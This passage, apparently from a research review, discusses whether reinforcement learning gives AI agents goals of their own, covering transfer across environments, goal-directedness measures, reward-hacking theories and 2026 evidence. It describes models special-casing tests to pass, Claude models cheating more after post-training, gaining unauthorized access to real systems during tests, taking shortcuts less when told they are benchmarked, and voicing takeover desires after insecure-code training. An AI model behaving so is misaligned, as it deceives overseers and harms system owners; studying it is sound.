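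Other teams train agents to carry information from one session or task to the next. In the shopping environment of *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), an agent makes purchases over six sessions. Between sessions, the program clears the transcript and keeps only the files the agent has saved, so a later purchase can succeed only if the agent recorded the right details. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) reward agents for a similar ability across a long sequence of tasks, in which the agent explores an environment and keeps updating its own description of it.

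*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in asynchronous environments, where events can happen while the agent is still deciding what to do. The benchmark measures whether agents cope with these conditions, but it can't show by itself whether reinforcement learning on separate tasks prepared them for it.

Most of these agents also stop learning once their developers release them. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that they should keep learning, because no finite training can cover everything an agent will encounter. For now, an agent that has learned to recover within one task usually starts the next with the same weights and any notes its harness has saved.

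### From one environment to many

Training may mostly teach habits that help wherever they suit the situation, which would reconcile the results from different environments. Writing good search queries helps in both shopping and quizzes, and running calculations helps in both chemistry and mathematics, but choosing from a list of actions helps only in environments that provide one.

This also helps explain why Xi and colleagues found small gains in new environments while Liu and colleagues found losses. Xi and colleagues started from models with no special training in any of the environments, so training in one could teach general habits such as issuing one valid command at a time. Liu and colleagues had already prepared their models for some of the test environments, so the models had skills there that further training could erode, and less room to improve. The two teams also used different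 model families, so this explanation remains a guess.

Leading commercial models train in a wider range of environments than these small ones, which probably favors transfer. A model that trains in a single environment can earn full reward by relying on that environment's quirks. If it trains in hundreds, it earns far more from habits that work in most of them than from habits that work in only one. A broad collection is also more likely to include an environment similar to the model's next task.

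Cheng and colleagues' results show that a small model can be a misleading guide to how stronger models will perform. When they gave GPT-5 a bare computer without further training, its mathematics score rose from 87.8% to 97.9%, while Qwen3-4B's score fell from 46.0% to 32.5% with the same computer. On ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 5 scored higher than the Qwen model trained on similar tasks.

But developers of commercial agents would include terminals and office software in training. An environment that is new to a 4-billion-parameter research model may resemble ones that GPT-5 or Claude trained in, and outsiders can't tell without knowing what those training environments were. The strong scores could reflect skills that transfer widely, or training so broad that little transfer was necessary.

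## Does the training give a model goals of its own?

A model trained in hundreds of environments may do well in most of them without having a goal of its own, meaning one it would pursue even if nobody asked it to.

A model's success at a task can't show whether it has goals of its own. An agent that aims to help, one that aims for a high score and one that has only good habits would all repair a faulty function when asked. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success becomes a weaker sign of good aims as models improve, because a capable model with a different aim may find it useful to follow instructions.

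### Would it act differently if the world changed?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock can block a pipe perfectly, but it is not an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. Now suppose somebody swaps these probabilities by putting the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this. Whether it switches to going left shows whether it was going right to get the cheese or just out of habit.

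By this definition, the reinforcement learning process counts as an agent, because training in a changed environment would produce a different policy. The finished policy usually doesn't count, since its weights are frozen. Kenton and colleagues compare the finished policy to a thermostat. If the heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this. Simple agents get much of their apparent purpose from the process that made them.

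Language models complicate this because they can adapt without any change to their weights. If a model is told in its prompt that the heater now cools, it can work out that it should leave the heater off. But agents don't always adapt this way. The ALFWorld-trained model behaved more like the thermostat when it kept sending nearly identical search queries.

The definition also gives only a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how goal-directed a system is by how accurately a goal predicts its behavior.

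### Effort towards somebody else's goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities for the goal in its prompt:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀).

Here R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R\* is the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A weak model that uses its abilities fully has a GD of 1, which is higher than the GD of a strong model that uses only some of its abilities.

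In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Its measurements are noisy, so it should measure each block several times. To estimate R\*, the researchers separately tested how well the model could judge the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build with errors of that size. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's abilities allow 17 cm and its actual towers average 16 cm, its GD is 0.5.

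The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most didn't use their full abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat.

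The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests persistence is a fairly stable trait of a model. But the tests measure persistence towards a goal somebody else set, so a perfectly obedient tool would get a perfect score. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure goals from fine-tuning, such as keeping answers short, which could lower the score. They also left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies, so the results don't show how reinforcement learning affects goal-directedness.

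### A coding agent that special-cases its tests

Unintended aims are easier to see in reward hacking. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rogero (2026) explains that most training scores are proxies. Passing tests stands in for working code, for example, and user ratings stand in for helpful conversation. A model hacks the reward when it finds an undesirable strategy that scores well on the proxy.

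In the earlier example, an online shop's page-counting function rounds down. The tests require 4 pages for 10 products at 3 per page, and 3 pages for 9 products. The correct fix is to round up, but the model could instead add a line that returns 4 whenever there are exactly 10 products. Both tests would pass and the attempt would earn a reward of 1, even though a shop with 11 products would still hide the last two.

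Suppose that, in a group of eight attempts, one adds this special case, one rounds up and six fail. GRPO gives both successes an advantage of +1.73 and makes both more likely. Which one comes to dominate depends on how often the model produces each. If it special-cases in 20% of its attempts and rounds up in 5%, the special case gets the same reinforcement four times as often, so its lead tends to grow. A hidden test with 11 products would reverse this, but only if someone thought to write one.

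We can't tell from the special case alone what the model was aiming for, if anything. The table lists four possible causes and what each would lead a capable model to do in new situations, if the model knew about the change.

| Cause of the special case | A checker rejects special cases | Hidden tests decide the score | Full reward for leaving the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of patching failed tests | Special-cases | Special-cases | Ignores the offer |
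| An aim to pass the visible tests | Rounds up | Special-cases | Ignores the offer |
| An aim to get a high score | Rounds up | Rounds up | Accepts |
| A long-term aim that depends on being released | Rounds up | Rounds up | Declines if accepting would prevent release |

All four would have earned the same reward during the original training, so any reason to expect one over the others must come from something other than that reward, and researchers disagree about what that is.

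### Reward as a shaper of habits

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that an agent trained with rewards usually won't come to pursue reward itself. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, as in the last column of the table.

His argument starts from what an update does. If a robot gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a can, its network is processing trash, cans and arm movements at that moment, so the update strengthens those computations. It can't strengthen a plan to obtain reward if the robot had no such plan. If the can is in a blue room, every reward also coincides with blue walls, but nobody expects the robot to pursue them.

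Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for getting reward. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favors reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, yet it didn't produce people whose overriding aim is to pass on their genes. Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward, but only under conditions that realistic training doesn't meet, such as trying every option. In realistic training, an agent might never press its reward button, in which case it can't be reinforced for pressing it.

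Training can give a model a habit without an obvious aim. MIRI recounts that several versions of ChatGPT developed what looked like an obsession with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced this to a reward model that was supposed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality but also gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on those models' outputs, which spread the habit. We can explain this without supposing that ChatGPT wanted reward or wanted to talk about goblins.

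The best objection is that a language model, unlike the robot, has read about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. One of its attempts may therefore include the thought that the tests check only two inputs, and if the attempt succeeds, training strengthens that thought. Turner noted at the time that he hadn't yet analyzed the effect of pretraining. He also granted that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, because those thoughts would be useful in every task, while a habit such as picking up trash is useful in only a few.

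### What does training select for?

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) develop the selection argument more carefully in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They argue that a pattern inside a model gains influence to the extent that the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen that pattern. They treat a motivation as a way of predicting what the model will do, and don't claim that it has to exist as a separate part of the network.

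Suppose a coding agent is rewarded for each test it passes, and one test wrongly requires 9 products to take up 4 pages. An agent that aims for a high score will pass that test and earn more reward than an agent that aims for working code. Flaws in the reward therefore put the developers' intended aim at a disadvantage.

In this simplified picture, three kinds of motivation lead a model to earn as much reward as possible. The model could pursue reward or something very close to it. It could pursue a long-term goal and score well in training as a means to that goal. Or it could have what Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge, a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that together produce the same behavior.

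The main argument against a patchwork of motives is that it fails in new environments. A model with a separate motive for each familiar task has none for an unfamiliar one, while a model that works out what would score well can apply the same approach anywhere, so training should strengthen the general motive more. If this is right, the variety of environments that helps skills transfer may also favor general aims. A patchwork would still be enough if developers used only a few types of reward.

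The argument's weak point is its assumption that training finds the best-scoring motives. Mallen and Shlegeris themselves expect that many current models finish training without trying some of the hacks that would have increased their reward, and so stay closer to how they were after pretraining. Developers also test models before release and will probably retrain a model that accepts a reward for obviously bad behavior in a test, so pursuing reward at every opportunity is not the best strategy.

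Some evidence also suggests that hacking can stay limited to certain tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model studied by Anthropic that sought out reward hacks when coding but behaved as intended in chat. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and had more trouble than expected getting reinforcement learning to produce hacking. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. In separate fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did so much more readily. So even if two models get the same reward for hacking, one may learn a trick for particular problems while the other learns a general tendency to hack.

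### Characters from pretraining

A third view is that the goals come mostly from pretraining. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note that a base model must predict text by and about all sorts of people, including fictional ones, and so needs some representation of what those people want. Later training refines one such character, the Assistant. On this view, a chatbot's goals are the Assistant's goals, and each training example changes them by providing evidence about what kind of character would respond that way.

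When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, it began to express desires to harm people or take over the world, although nothing in the examples required this. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely to be malicious, so the training made a malicious character more plausible.

A model trained on the same insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when researchers rewrote the prompts to ask for insecure code explicitly. This technique is called inoculation prompting, and Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play instead of for bullying. For the page-counting agent, it would mean telling the model during training that special cases are acceptable. The special case would earn the same reward but would no longer suggest that the programmer was dishonest.

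If framing matters this much, we can't predict a model's aims from the rewarded behavior alone. But the insecure-code experiments trained models on examples they were given, so they don't show how strongly framing affects a model that discovers a hack by itself during reinforcement learning.

Pretraining can also give a model a goal that it talks about but does not act on. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words implying that it had a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, the stock example in discussions of AI takeover. Its later training probably did not reward an interest in paperclips. A model's description of its own goals is therefore weak evidence of what it would do.

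A coin-flip experiment gives better evidence of a preference that nobody asked for. In one example, a user's message says that a coin will decide between two tasks. Heads means a dice problem, a type of task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails means planning how to poison a city's water. The message breaks off as the coin lands, and the model has to complete it. Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks and coin assignments, the trained model consistently favored the side assigned to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

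Training had thus produced a preference that affected text outside the Assistant's own replies. This is hard to explain if the network only predicts text and the preference belongs to the character alone. But the experiment compared a base model with one that had been through all its later training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The preference, a dislike of poisoning cities, is also one that developers want a model to have.

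Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior without characters, which is the strongest reason to doubt that characters explain everything. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level starting from random weights, with no human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues accept that much more reinforcement learning could give language models aims that belong to no character. Their impression is that the persona model predicted behavior no worse in 2025 than before, even though such training grew substantially that year, but they think it plausible that the persona model will become much less useful.

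### Evidence from the models of 2026

Post-training can make a model cheat more than it would after pretraining alone. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared the model before and after post-training and found that cheating on tasks rose more than any other kind of misaligned behavior. Anthropic traced at least some of the changes to specific training data that reinforced related behavior.

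The same summary also includes a finding that fits the persona view. Internal activity associated with negative emotion, including one pattern labeled "desperate", preceded some of the hacks. One case involved a request to prove an inequality that couldn't be proved. A character modeled on people might well cheat under pressure, but the timing alone doesn't show that the emotion-like activity caused the cheating.

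Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because several incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it more uncertain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and another in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a British government test. Evaluators had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. These are serious failures, but they don't show that the models had goals of their own, since a model that goes too far in a hacking exercise may be pursuing its assigned goal without proper limits.

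In November, peralice (2026) tested motive more directly in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The study ran two Claude models on a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
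| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 cheated about as often either way, which is much what we would expect from a habit. Fable 5.2 adjusted to what the line implied. It might have been trying to do well on the benchmark, or it might have read the line as a hint that shortcuts weren't wanted, as an honest but careless worker would. The test took only a couple of days and used one task for this comparison, and peralice describes the findings as very tentative.

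This sensitivity makes every other test of a model's aims harder to interpret. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that readings of the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

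### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human preferences, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he means AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge and people would be powerless to stop them.

Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano is concerned that training rewards models for high scores and not for actually helping people, so they are learning to game the grading. In a later lecture, he added that models already adjust their behavior to what they think an evaluator is looking for, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models. But he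 told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

The evidence for the first part of this argument is good. Rewards are flawed, models exploit the flaws, and at least one recent model cheats less when told that it is in a benchmark. It is much less certain that this will lead to systems that pursue goals against human wishes. For that to happen, exploiting the grader would have to develop into a general aim that holds outside training, and experiments so far show a mixture of local tricks, habits and general tendencies.

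Nine months before the lectures, Marks and colleagues gave reasons for less alarm. If a model's goals are those of a human-like character, dangerous ones should be recognizably human, like ambition or resentment, rather than alien. The model should also represent them internally much as it represents the same traits in people described in its training data, so researchers would know what to look for. Developers could improve the character by changing how they frame training tasks and by adding training stories about AI systems that behave well.

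This reply depends on the character continuing to control the model's behavior as reinforcement learning grows, which its proponents don't take for granted. It also leaves the flawed rewards in place. In a later account of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behavior, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.
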